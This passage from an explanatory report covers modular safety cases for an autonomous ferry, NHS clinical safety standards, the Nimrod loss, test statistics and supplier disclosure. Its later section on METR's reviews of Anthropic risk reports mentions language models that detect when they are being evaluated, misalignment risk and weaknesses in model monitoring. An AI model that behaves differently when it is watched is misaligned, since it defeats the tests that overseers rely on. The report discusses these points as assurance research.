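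The revised contract wrongly guarantees something about the input, which the component does not control. A sensing supplier would make the same mistake if it guaranteed both an accuracy of 3 metres and dry weather. To prevent this, Yu and colleagues propose a rule that the component must have some way to meet its guarantee under every condition the assumptions allow. The supplier could still list dry weather as an assumption, and the integrator would then see that the guarantee does not cover rain.

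A guarantee can also depend on so many assumptions that it often does not apply. If it needs five assumptions to hold, and each holds 90% of the time independently of the others, all five hold only 59% of the time. The operator should compare the assumptions with its own weather and traffic records before accepting the contract.

Test scores can hide this problem. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for testing systems with AI components, measures how likely a component is to satisfy its contract by the probability that "if the assumptions hold, then the guarantee holds" is true of a run. That statement is true whenever the assumptions are false. Suppose the supplier's contract covers only clear weather, and the supplier simulates 100 crossings, 90 of them in rain. The software breaks its guarantee in one of the ten clear crossings. The contract is satisfied in 99% of the simulated crossings,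 but the software failed in 10% of those where the guarantee applied. An integrator should therefore ask how often the assumptions held, and how often the guarantee held when they did.

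## Building a safety case from parts owned by different parties

Once the parties have agreed on their assurance contracts, they can build the safety case in pieces that match those contracts. McGeorge and Glomsrud use one assurance module for each guarantee and one for each refinement, which links two parties' statements. Each module has its own argument and evidence, so its owner can complete it before the others are ready.

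### Twelve modules for the ferry

The ferry's published contracts contain seven guarantees and five links. The table lists the resulting modules. The owners are plausible examples, but McGeorge and Glomsrud do place the links at the level of the whole system, so in practice the integrator is responsible for them.

| No. | The module has to show that | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The ferry keeps a safe minimum distance from obstacles | Integrator |
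| 2 | The planning software can take responsibility for that distance | Supplier of the planning software |
| 3 | The planning software provides a next setpoint that keeps the ferry safe | Supplier of the planning software |
| 4 | The situational awareness software provides obstacle data to the agreed accuracy | Supplier of that software |
| 5 | The same software provides the ferry's own data to the agreed accuracy | Supplier of that software |
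| 6 | The dynamic positioning system brings the ferry to the setpoint | Supplier of that system |
| 7 | The ferry has a valid route and a safe minimum distance | Operator |
| 8 | The operator's settings are the ones the planning software needs | Integrator |
| 9 | The obstacle data are good enough for the planning software | Integrator |
| 10 | The ferry's own data are good enough for the planning software | Integrator |
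| 11 | The positioning is accurate enough for the planning software | Integrator |
| 12 | The dynamic positioning system receives the setpoints it needs | Integrator |

To complete module 9, the integrator needs to know the accuracy one supplier guarantees, the accuracy the other assumes, and how each figure is defined. It doesn't need either supplier's code, so the firms' reluctance to share details matters less than it did for the single safety case.

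The count of five links is slightly uncertain. The published contracts don't yet list a sixth, but a diagram in the 2025 paper labels six, and McGeorge and Glomsrud's rule about system contracts would also require a sixth, between the planning software's guarantee and the ferry's own contract.

### Replacing a supplier

If the integrator switches to another firm's situational awareness software, the new supplier has to write modules 4 and 5, and the integrator has to redo links 9 and 10. The other eight modules can stay as they are if the new software fits the old contract.

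The new module may not fit the rest of the safety case. If the old software was accurate to 3 metres and the new software only to 4, link 9 fails. The planning software then has to allow for a larger error, so module 3 has to be reviewed again, and possibly modules 1 and 2. Or the new cameras may need cleaning every hour. Somebody, probably the operator, has to guarantee that, and the safety case needs a module for the guarantee and another for the link. Dividing the case into modules shows the integrator which parts to check after a change, though the change can still spread from one module to others.

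McGeorge and Glomsrud expect the largest savings when a company sells many variants of one product. For example, a shipyard with three sensing packages, two planning programs and two thruster systems could combine these seven components into 12 different ferries. It would assure each component once, and check the link between each pair of components that might work together once. Trials of the whole vessel would be harder to reuse.

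### Four rules of thumb

In their 2024 paper, McGeorge and Glomsrud give four rules for keeping such a safety case manageable:

1. Use arguments only for argumentation. Project plans, system diagrams and descriptions of test methods belong in their own documents, which the safety case can cite.
2. Build the argument around established theories. If engineers have an accepted way to test thrusters, the safety case should refer to it and explain why it suits this ferry.
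3. Put complexity inside modules that people can assure separately.
4. Make the structure of the safety case follow the structure of the system.

The fourth rule is the most useful when several firms are involved, because their responsibilities are usually divided by component. It also limits what each person has to learn. Whoever lays out the modules has to understand contract theory, but a camera specialist can then complete a module by arguing from a list of assumptions to a guarantee about cameras.

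The second rule needs care with AI. A method that is well established for conventional software may provide little evidence about an image classifier, and a brief reference to it can look like stronger support than it is. Explaining why the method suits the case therefore matters more than citing it.

### Three other ways to divide a safety case

Many engineers draw safety arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). *Assurance Aware Contract-based Design for Safety-Critical Systems* (Sljivo, 2018) illustrates it with a factory press. The top box contains the claim that the press is acceptably safe to operate. Below it are claims about particular hazards, such as the press trapping the operator's hands, and below those is the evidence, such as an analysis of possible faults. Other symbols mark the context, assumptions and justifications.

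Engineers can divide a large GSN diagram into modules. An "away goal" in one module refers to a claim that another module supports, so engineers don't have to repeat the argument. McGeorge and Glomsrud draw their modules in a slightly modified form of GSN. GSN is only a notation, so engineers still have to decide where one module ends and the next begins. The assurance contracts determine those boundaries for the ferry.

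A neat diagram can also give false confidence. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft, describes GSN charts that were yards long. He also warned that people who start from the claim that a system is safe may collect support for it instead of looking for dangers.

Another problem is that car-parts suppliers often develop a component before they know which car it will go into. ISO 26262, the car-safety standard, calls such a component a "safety element out of context". The supplier makes assumptions about what the car will require of the component and provide to it, assures the component on that basis, and passes the assumptions to the car maker, who must check them against the actual car. Glomsrud and colleagues apply the same idea to components whose eventual use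 is still unclear.

Sljivo adds contracts to this arrangement and separates those that hold in every system from those that hold only in some. Sljivo also argues that customers should be able to reuse the supplier's argument and evidence along with the component, since a safety case can cost more to develop than the system itself. The thesis applies the approach in industrial case studies of a fuel-level estimation system and a loading arm's control unit.

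The scheme closest to DNV's is in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022), a paper from the German institute Fraunhofer IESE. Each component has one interface for what it guarantees and another for what it demands, and the manufacturer makes sure the interfaces match. Each party also makes its own top-level claims: the supplier about properties of its component, the manufacturer about the system's safety in its intended use, and the operating company about the system's safety as the company actually uses it.

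Sometimes no component can guarantee what another component demands. In Adler and Klaes's example, an infrared camera can detect a worker only if body heat shows through the worker's clothes. No other component can ensure this, so it becomes a restriction on use, perhaps a dress code. A thermal camera on the ferry would have the same problem with a swimmer in a wetsuit, but the operator couldn't control what swimmers wear.

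The Fraunhofer scheme packages the safety case in a formal description called a Digital Dependability Identity, which links the argument to the hazard analysis, the system's architecture and models of how faults spread. An assessor can use it to trace where an assumption came from, which a contract alone does not allow. But the supplier has to reveal more, which the ferry's partners were reluctant to do. A project could compromise by giving the full package to an assessor and only the guarantees and demands to the other firms.

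### Two safety cases for each product in the NHS

The National Health Service in England has used a divided safety case on a large scale since 2009. One standard, DCB0129, applies to manufacturers of health IT systems, and another, DCB0160, applies to the hospitals and other organisations that deploy them. Both lead to a clinical safety case. According to *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, this is usually an argument that people have understood and dealt with the relevant risks.

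*Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) explains that a product needs only one DCB0129 case, which every customer can reuse. Each organisation that deploys the product then has to write its own DCB0160 case for its circumstances. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires the supplier's documents to be good enough for the customer to make an informed risk assessment.

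A hospital may use software that listens to consultations and writes the clinical notes. The manufacturer may identify a wrongly recorded drug dose as a hazard and rely on the doctor to check the notes. The hospital then has to establish whether its doctors have time to do so. In DNV's terms, the manufacturer has made an assumption and the hospital has to satisfy it. But the NHS pair has no separate module for the link, so the hospital has to find the assumption in the manufacturer's documents. If the hospital connects this software to its prescribing system, it is also the integrator, because each manufacturer's safety case covers only its own product.

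The current versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160 date from 2018. Health organisations must "have regard to" them, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Changes to the law in 2025 and 2026 allow standards to impose a stronger duty to comply, including on IT providers, but NHS England expects to use those powers only in future revisions. In focus groups, manufacturers, care providers and safety specialists wanted to keep the standards mandatory. They also said the standards are too weakly enforced and lack guidance on AI, interactions between complex systems and cooperation between organisations. A public consultation on revising both standards closed on 11 September 2026.

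Compliance has been poor. In early 2025, Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations, of which 178 reported a total of 14,747 deployments. Where the organisations gave details of assurance, about 17% of deployments had both safety cases, 13% had one and 70% had neither. Only 13 organisations said that everything they used was fully assured. These figures count documents, so they do not show how many products were dangerous or whether the existing documents were any good.

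A follow-up study, which BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* summarised in August 2026, looked for the reasons. It found poor understanding of the standards, weak governance, and no routine monitoring or enforcement. NHS trusts had an average of 1.3 full-time clinical safety officers, the clinicians who oversee this work, and many of them had other duties. The earlier study found an average of 107 deployments per trust, which suggests about 80 for each full-time officer.

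The manufacturer does the half of the work that can be reused, while hundreds of hospitals each have to repeat the other half. The researchers propose combining central assessment with local risk management, so that hospitals could share the analysis of common hazards and concentrate on local ones, such as their doctors not having time to read the notes.

### How doubts add up

Even if every party completes its modules, each of them may contain a mistake. Call a module sound if its conclusion is true: the guarantee really does hold whenever its assumptions hold, or the link really does hold. If each of the ferry's 12 modules is sound with probability 0.99 and mistakes occur independently, the probability that all 12 are sound is

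0.99¹² ≈ 0.886

Mistakes may not be independent, since one tired engineer can make the same error in several modules. Even so, as with component failure rates, the chance that at least one module is unsound is at most the sum of the separate chances. Here that sum is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, so all 12 are sound with probability at least 0.88. This lower bound falls quickly as the number of modules grows.

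| Modules, each sound with probability 0.99 | All sound, if independent | All sound, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.886 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.605 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0 |

To be sure of reaching 0.99 for the whole ferry, the parties would have to reduce the chance of a mistake in each module to about one in 1,200.

The ferry can be safe even if a module is unsound, for instance because the safety margin is wider than necessary, so these figures do not mean that it has a 12% chance of a collision. The 0.88 is not the probability that the ferry is safe either, because it supports the ferry's guarantee only if the modules and links cover everything the guarantee depends on. If there were a 10% chance that the modules and links left out something important, the assured minimum would fall to 0.78.

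McGeorge and Glomsrud reject this kind of calculation because nobody has an objective way to assign the probabilities. Nobody has, for example, examined a thousand comparable modules and counted how many were sound. They quote a manifesto by Bloomfield and Rushby that also advises against quantifying how strongly a claim is supported. Conflicts of interest strengthen the objection, because each supplier would choose the number for its own module and have an incentive to make it high.

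The objection applies to numbers for confidence in the argument, so engineers can still use numbers about the system itself. If a supplier's guarantee contains a percentage, engineers should use it when they calculate how the ferry will behave, and the safety case has to show that the percentage is reliable. McGeorge and Glomsrud would keep confidence in the argument separate from numbers about the system, and calculate the effects of errors in a model of the system. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) likewise treats assurance as justifying that harmful behaviour will stay below some limit, such as once in a million demands.

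McGeorge and Glomsrud ask whether the support for a claim is strong and objective, instead of using probabilities. Support is objective if the parties have done enough to guard against bias, conflicts of interest and outdated habits. It is strong if it is also relevant and there is enough of it. Like Bloomfield and Rushby, they look for an "indefeasible" argument, meaning that people have dealt with every credible doubt and so do not expect new information to overturn the conclusion.

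One suggestion is to combine the results using a logic with three values, usually true, false and undecided. If eleven of the modules are acceptable but the owner of the twelfth has not finished testing it, the claim about the ferry is undecided. Averaging the results might instead let the eleven good ones outweigh the missing one.

McGeorge and Glomsrud also avoid safety integrity levels, which standards use to set how much care a safety function needs according to the risk. They doubt that experience with older technology justifies such rules for AI. Adler and Klaes note that the strictest level allows one failure per 10,000 to 100,000 demands, but models for common classification tasks make one mistake per 10 to 1,000.

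The three-valued method has a weakness too, because it ignores how many modules there are. If people accept every module, the result is "true" for 12 modules or 1,200, although an undetected mistake is much more likely with 1,200. The probabilities may be guesses, but they show how fast small doubts accumulate. A project team could reasonably use the three values to decide whether the safety case is complete, and the probabilities as a reason to check modules more strictly as their number grows.

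### Can sound parts make an unsound whole?

According to contract theory, if the modules and the links between them are sound, the whole is sound. This holds only for what the contracts describe, and only if the links do not form a loop.

The ferry's contracts contain such a circle. The planning software's contract guarantees a safe next setpoint, assuming the dynamic positioning system moves the ferry as instructed. The dynamic positioning system's contract guarantees that it will move the ferry, assuming it receives a setpoint. If no setpoint ever arrives and the ferry never moves, neither party has broken its contract. The parties can break the circle by adding times to the contracts. The first setpoint must not depend on any earlier movement, and each later one must depend only on what the ferry has already done.

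Missing assumptions are a bigger problem. For example, the missing limit on the age of the data would make module 3 unsound, and the theory would not reveal the gap. According to McGeorge and Glomsrud's 2025 paper, the knowledge needed to find such gaps comes from assuring the system fully. So the parties can do much of their work separately, but they cannot be confident in their lists of assumptions until someone has studied how the parts behave together.

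Two components can also share a cause of failure that neither owner can see. Rain that blinds two sensors at once is fairly easy to foresee, but a shared model is not. For example, the ferry might have an ordinary camera and a backup thermal camera from two suppliers who started from the same image-recognition model. If that model has trouble recognising an overturned kayak, then in the worst case the backup misses every kayak that the first camera misses.

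Each supplier may report its own failure rate correctly, so neither one's modules would reveal that their components tend to fail together. Calculating the combined confidence in the modules wouldn't reveal it either. When mistakes tend to occur together, they are concentrated in fewer cases, so the probability that all 12 modules are sound rises, up to 0.99, even though the same tendency makes a backup less valuable.

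The integrator can treat independence as an assumption that needs its own link and evidence. It would ask both suppliers which model and data they started from. If the suppliers want to keep this from each other, an assessor could ask instead. The integrator should also ask who controls later versions. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out that a third party may update a model without the system's owner having any say, and here one update could alter both cameras at once.

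Bloomfield and Rushby argue that complex systems often fail because of unforeseen interactions between components that each work as specified. They say such interactions wholly or partly caused disasters including the Three Mile Island accident, the Boeing 737 MCAS crashes and the loss of the Norwegian frigate *Helge Ingstad*. They also argue that people often draw the system's boundary too narrowly, leaving out the organisations and society around it.

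For example, two autonomous ferries on crossing routes might both keep their guarantees by stopping at a safe distance from each other, but block the river while a rescue boat tries to get through. A guarantee for the city's transport network, like the one that keeps robotaxis out of emergency lanes, could cover this, but only if somebody identifies the problem first. Hazard analysis helps, and trials of the complete system can reveal interactions that nobody predicted. Glomsrud and colleagues therefore plan field trials and simulations of the whole ferry, alongside the assurance of its components.

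Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, make a related objection to safety case proposals for advanced AI models, such as one to give the first stage of a model's training its own case. They argue that this loses the main benefit of a safety case, a view of the whole system, because decisions at one stage of development affect the others. They accept that a safety case may include analyses of individual components, so their objection applies more strongly to separate cases that nobody brings together than to modules that support a common claim about the whole system.

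There is very little evidence on whether modular safety cases work better in practice than undivided ones. McGeorge and Glomsrud report that, in their experience, starting from modules gives simpler safety cases than dividing up a large one, but they give no measurements. Glomsrud and colleagues leave out the steps for assuring the links between the ferry's components, so their paper does not demonstrate a complete modular case. A workshop of industry, insurance and standards experts gave the Fraunhofer proposal a first rating, and Sljivo's case studies show that the contract method is feasible. None of these studies built both a modular and an undivided safety case for the same system and compared how many dangerous mistakes each revealed. Such a comparison would be expensive, but a project could start by planting known mistakes in both versions and asking assessors to find them.

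### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe shortly after mid-air refuelling. A safety case completed the year before should have revealed the danger. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of Haddon-Cave's inquiry, examined why it did not.

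Three organisations worked on the Nimrod safety case between 2001 and 2005. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third. The technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. According to the review's findings, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified" at the handover, but gave the impression that it had completed its task. The review also found that BAE Systems deliberately did not disclose how much work remained.

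The manufacturer's list included the fire hazard as number H73, one of the hazards left open and unclassified. The customer and the adviser accepted the work even though the information needed to question the safety case existed. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, the ministry accepted it with little review or challenge. Haddon-Cave says the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint presentation.

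The people who flew and maintained the aircraft were the most likely to know about fuel leaks, but they took no part in the safety case. Very few of those at the aircraft's home base knew that it existed. The review found all three organisations at fault. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in its own procedures and apologised.

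The aircraft also shows how a danger can arise from the way parts interact. The original design had hot-air pipes in the fuselage. The manufacturer added another hot-air system in about 1979 and permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. An assurance contract for the refuelling equipment would have had to include the assumption that leaking fuel could not reach a hot pipe, and somebody would have had to show that this was true.

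The Nimrod's safety case was divided by phase, so each organisation could treat the difficult hazards as someone else's job in an earlier or later phase. Dividing the work by guarantee might therefore have helped. With modules and a three-valued logic, the claim about the whole aircraft would have stayed undecided while hazard H73 was open. But this works only if the owner of that claim can see the status of every module, so a supplier that hides unfinished work can defeat a modular safety case as easily as any other.

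Haddon-Cave's review drew a different lesson and recommended a single, concise "risk case" for each type of aircraft. The regulator would own it and the armed services would help to write it, instead of industry being paid to produce it. The new name was meant to stop people from assuming that an aircraft was safe. According to a statement by Haddon-Cave (2009, *Nimrod Review*), the ministry accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations, but Feakins and colleagues report that it later rejected risk cases.

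An armed service that operates its own aircraft can take the work in-house more easily than a ferry operator that buys software from several firms. The ferry's suppliers will have to write some of the modules, because only they know enough about their components. One party can still own the claim about the whole ferry. That would be the integrator, which owns module 1. The integrator should be able to see which of the other modules are still open, even if it cannot see their contents. The shore supervisors should read the case before anyone signs it.

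## Getting evidence from suppliers who will not disclose everything

Even when every owner has marked its module complete, the integrator has to decide whether to believe them. The supplier of the boat-recognition software may have good evidence but prefer to keep it private, or it may have very little. Asking for "all safety documentation" rarely shows which is true, because the supplier can refuse such a broad request or answer it with thousands of irrelevant pages. Starting from one claim and asking for the few facts that would support or refute it works better.

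### From the claim to the evidence

DNV's method for the ferry divides the evidence about a component into three kinds:

- observations of how the component behaves, from trials, simulations or everyday operation
- insights into how it works inside
- circumstantial evidence about the developer, such as its knowledge and its ability to do the job

Glomsrud and colleagues want observations, and preferably insights, to be stated in the same terms as the assurance contract. A test record should show whether the contract's assumptions held and whether its guarantee did. The parties can then judge the evidence by its strength, relevance and coverage. For example, 50,000 images from a calm lake may be strong evidence of accuracy on that lake, but they are less relevant to a tidal river and don't cover rain.

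The table applies the three kinds to the sample guarantee for the boat-recognition software.

| Part of the guarantee | Observation | Insight | Circumstantial evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of at most 3 metres in 99.9% of images | Trials with a satellite positioning receiver on a kayak | Which boats and weather the training images contain | The developer's record on similar rivers |
| Never more than five bad images in a row | Crossings with the sun low over the water | How the software combines successive images | How the developer handled earlier faults of this kind |
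| Data at most half a second old | Times recorded in the ferry's logs | The longest possible computing time on the ferry's processor | Experience with software that has to meet deadlines |

The second row needs insight, because no number of tests can establish "never". Suppose the software contains a simple rule that compares each image with radar and reports a sensor fault after five mismatches in a row. The integrator needs to see that rule and the evidence that the radar comparison works, but not the image-recognition model, which the supplier probably most wants to protect.

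Circumstantial evidence is the weakest of the three, since a competent firm can still make a bad component. But it is also the easiest to get, and it affects how far the integrator should trust everything else the supplier provides. For example, if a supplier warned its customers about a fault before any of them noticed it, they have a reason to believe its other reports.

A language model's explanation of itself needs testing like any of its other outputs. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* warns that a model asked to explain itself will produce a plausible explanation with no necessary connection to the truth.

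### Five levels of access

What evidence an outsider can collect depends on how far the supplier lets it in.

| Level of access | What it can establish | What it cannot establish | Legitimate reasons to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published documents | What the supplier claims, and the limits it admits | Whether the claims are true or complete | Rivals and attackers can read them too |
| Confidential documents, such as fault lists and full test reports | Whether the supplier's argument holds together, and what the public version omits | Whether the documents match the actual component | Trade secrets, personal data, promises to other customers |
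| Black-box testing: the outsider chooses inputs and sees outputs | How the component behaves on those inputs | Why it behaves that way, and what it does elsewhere | Cost, and the risk that someone uses the outputs to copy the model |
| Testing on the supplier's premises, with its tools and staff | Whether the supplier's own results are reproducible, and how unreleased versions behave | Anything the staff keep out of sight | Security, staff time, exposure of other projects |
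| Full inspection by an assessor under a confidentiality agreement | Whether the evidence supports the claim, as far as current methods allow | How the component behaves in conditions that nobody has studied | Theft of the model, or data that the supplier has no right to share |

A higher level of access doesn't always replace a lower one. An assessor who reads every line of code may learn less about how a system behaves in rain than an integrator who has only black-box access but can spray the system with water. Full inspection also requires everyone who isn't part of it to take the assessor's word.

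When a supplier refuses to disclose something, the integrator can ask for the same information in a form that addresses the supplier's concern. If the training images are a trade secret, the supplier can report how many show kayaks in rain. If a list of failures would help someone build a boat that the software can't detect, an assessor can read the list and tell the integrator how common the failures are. A supplier that rejects all such alternatives may be hiding a bad result, or it may be a small firm that has never tested in rain and doesn't want to admit it. The integrator has to plan the same way in either case.

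Missing supplier evidence can be expensive. In the earlier example, knowing the largest error in rain let the parties widen the margin, which cost €50,000, instead of suspending the service in rain, which would have cost €300,000. That made the supplier's figure worth up to €250,000 to the project, so the operator could reasonably pay for the tests.

### What model providers must tell their customers

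A firm that builds on a general-purpose model usually starts with documents, and often gets nothing more. The EU AI Act sets a minimum. Under Article 53, the provider must give firms that want to build the model into their own systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations well and to meet their own duties under the Act. The information must include:

- the tasks the provider intends the model for, and the kinds of system that can use it
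- the acceptable use policy, the licence and the release date
- the model's architecture and number of parameters
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the software, tools and instructions needed to integrate it
- the type and origin of the data used for training, testing and validation, where applicable, and how the provider selected and cleaned it

The provider may protect its trade secrets in doing so. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. All providers must also publish a summary of their training content.

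That list does not include test results. The provider of a model with systemic risk has to record its evaluations and their results for the EU's AI Office, but the Act does not expressly entitle customers to the same record. The ferry's integrator, which wants a language model to summarise harbour radio messages, would learn the maximum message length the model accepts, but not necessarily how often it leaves out a warning. The general duty to explain limitations might cover that omission rate if the provider has measured it.

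An AI bill of materials has a narrower scope, listing what is inside the product. It adds models and datasets to the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the programs and libraries that a product contains. An entry for a model might give its name, version, supplier, licence and digital fingerprint, the model it derives from and the data used to train it. Two widely used formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have had fields for this since 2023 and 2024 respectively. If both of the ferry's camera suppliers filled in the "derives from" field, the integrator could see whether the two cameras share a model.

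Formats for bills of materials are more developed than their use in practice. The AI Act doesn't require suppliers to give customers a bill of materials. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of many connected products to have one from December 2027, but it only has to cover the top level of software components, and they don't have to publish it. A bill of materials also depends on each supplier knowing and reporting what it received from the one before, so if one firm doesn't report, every firm after it lacks that information.

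Voluntary disclosure by the large developers is patchy. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their models. The average score was about 40, down from 58 the year before.

| Company | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Writer | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 |
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
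| Amazon | 39 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| DeepSeek | 32 |
| Meta | 31 |
| Alibaba | 26 |
| Mistral | 18 |
| xAI and Midjourney | 14 each |

Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added indicators and companies that year. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use the models and what effects this has. For a downstream firm, the missing information about training data matters most, because without it the firm can't tell whether the model has seen anything like its own inputs. The scores measure openness, not safety, so IBM's 95 isn't evidence that its model makes fewer mistakes. It does suggest that companies can make most of these disclosures despite commercial secrecy.

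### How many tests it takes

Black-box testing lets the integrator check behaviour without asking the supplier to explain anything, but supporting a claim about rare failures takes a large number of tests.

Let p be the chance that a crossing brings the ferry unsafely close to another boat. If crossings are independent and all have the same chance, the probability of n crossings without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a perfect record would happen only 5% of the time:

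(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean crossings, the integrator can therefore say with 95% confidence only that p is below about 1 in 100. To claim that p is below 1 in 10,000, it needs 30,000 clean crossings. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the integrator would then need about 47,000 crossings to support the same claim.

Suppose the ferry makes ten crossings an hour for 4,000 hours a year, or 40,000 crossings.

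| Failure rate to rule out | Unsafe passes per year at that rate | Clean crossings needed | Time needed on the river |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 40 | 3,000 | 4 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 30,000 | 9 months |
| 1 in 400,000 | 1 in ten years | 1.2 million | 30 years |

Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 would allow four unsafe passes a year, which the maritime authority might well reject. Simulation can supply a million crossings, but the result is only as good as the simulator. Knowing how the software works can reduce the number of tests needed. For instance, if the software provably treats a boat approaching from the left as the mirror image of one from the right, the same test covers both.

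The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real use, and a supplier can break this assumption without falsifying any results. If it rains during 15% of crossings and the supplier runs all 30,000 tests in dry weather, the bound applies only to dry weather. The software could fail in 1 of every 100 wet crossings, which would make the overall failure rate at least 0.15 × 0.01, or about 1 in 670. Even if the supplier adds 300 wet tests and the software passes them all, the integrator still can't rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 in rain.

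Near-copies of one test add little evidence. Suppose the supplier simulates 100 traffic situations 300 times each, changing only the waves. If success depends almost entirely on the traffic, the supplier has run about 100 independent tests, not 30,000, and the bound on the failure rate is 3 in 100.

The supplier may also fix the software after each failure and repeat the same tests until it passes them all. This is a sensible way to improve software, but the final passing result is weak evidence of how it will handle new situations. The integrator needs tests the developer has never seen, and test conditions that still hold when nobody is checking. The second requirement is a serious concern for language models because some can detect when they are being evaluated. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

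The supplier may choose which results to report. If the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, a set of 30,000 tests has a 5% chance of showing no failures. A supplier that runs ten such sets has a 40% chance of getting at least one with no failures to show its customers. The parties can prevent this by agreeing on the tests beforehand and recording every run, including those with failures.

### What METR saw that the public did not

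METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports with different levels of access. Readers can compare these reviews to see what an outsider can learn from published evidence and from confidential evidence.

In a 2025 pilot, METR received redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models (METR, 2025). It then obtained more evidence in writing and in conversation, and both Anthropic's report and METR's review went through several revisions. For a later report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version (METR, 2026).

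Such access can show that a conclusion is right but the argument for it is poor. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The claim relied partly on a small staff survey, and Anthropic's summary counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. In a modular safety case, an assessor in this position should reject the module and ask for the better evidence, because the next module may rely on the same survey.

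*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) is the clearest case of withheld evidence changing a reviewer's mind. It assessed the claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) was low. The reviewers read the internal version of the report but had no further access to Anthropic.

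Their best guess was that Anthropic was right. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause such harm, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the internal version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

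The private examples did not overturn the conclusion, but they changed the reasons for it, which matters when models become more capable. If the risk is low because monitoring works, a more capable model may be safe under the same monitoring, but if it is low because the model can't do much harm, that reassurance disappears as capabilities grow. A customer who had read only the public version would have relied too much on the monitoring.

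Anthropic could veto publication of this review or redact any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, it redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback, none of which altered a conclusion. These terms did no visible harm here, but readers would not have known about a review that Anthropic had vetoed.

METR soon got much closer access under different terms. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, until late October, to study how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on the study, holding about 15 interviews and examining internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.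 Working unpaid removes the fee that compromised the auditors in Gujarat, but the assessor still depends on the company for future access.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential details from helping other AI companies move faster. Their agreement allowed METR to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

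Even with closer access, METR and Anthropic's own researchers remained significantly uncertain about how to interpret the evidence, much of which had several plausible readings. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low. It also said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

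The ferry's parties could easily copy the disclosure rule. Their confidentiality agreement would let a supplier remove trade secrets from the assessor's report, but not block the report or change its conclusion. The assessor could always say whether the conclusion relied on information that readers couldn't see. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR was able to state there that, except where the report noted otherwise, none of the four had redacted anything important to its conclusions.

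### Running a secret test on a secret model

An assessor is useful only if both sides trust it. A supplier may fear that the assessor will leak its model, and the assessor may not want the supplier to see its test in advance. Even after a fair test, the integrator can't be sure that the supplier delivers the model that passed. Two technologies can help, and both rely on a digital fingerprint, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file of any size. Changing the file changes the fingerprint, and it is practically impossible to find a second file with the same fingerprint.

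The first technology is secure hardware. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. A test would work as follows:

1. The supplier and the assessor agree on a program that loads a model, runs a test and reports the score. Both inspect its code and calculate its fingerprint.
2. A secure processor starts the program in sealed memory, calculates the fingerprint of what it has loaded, and signs it with a secret key that the chip's manufacturer built in.
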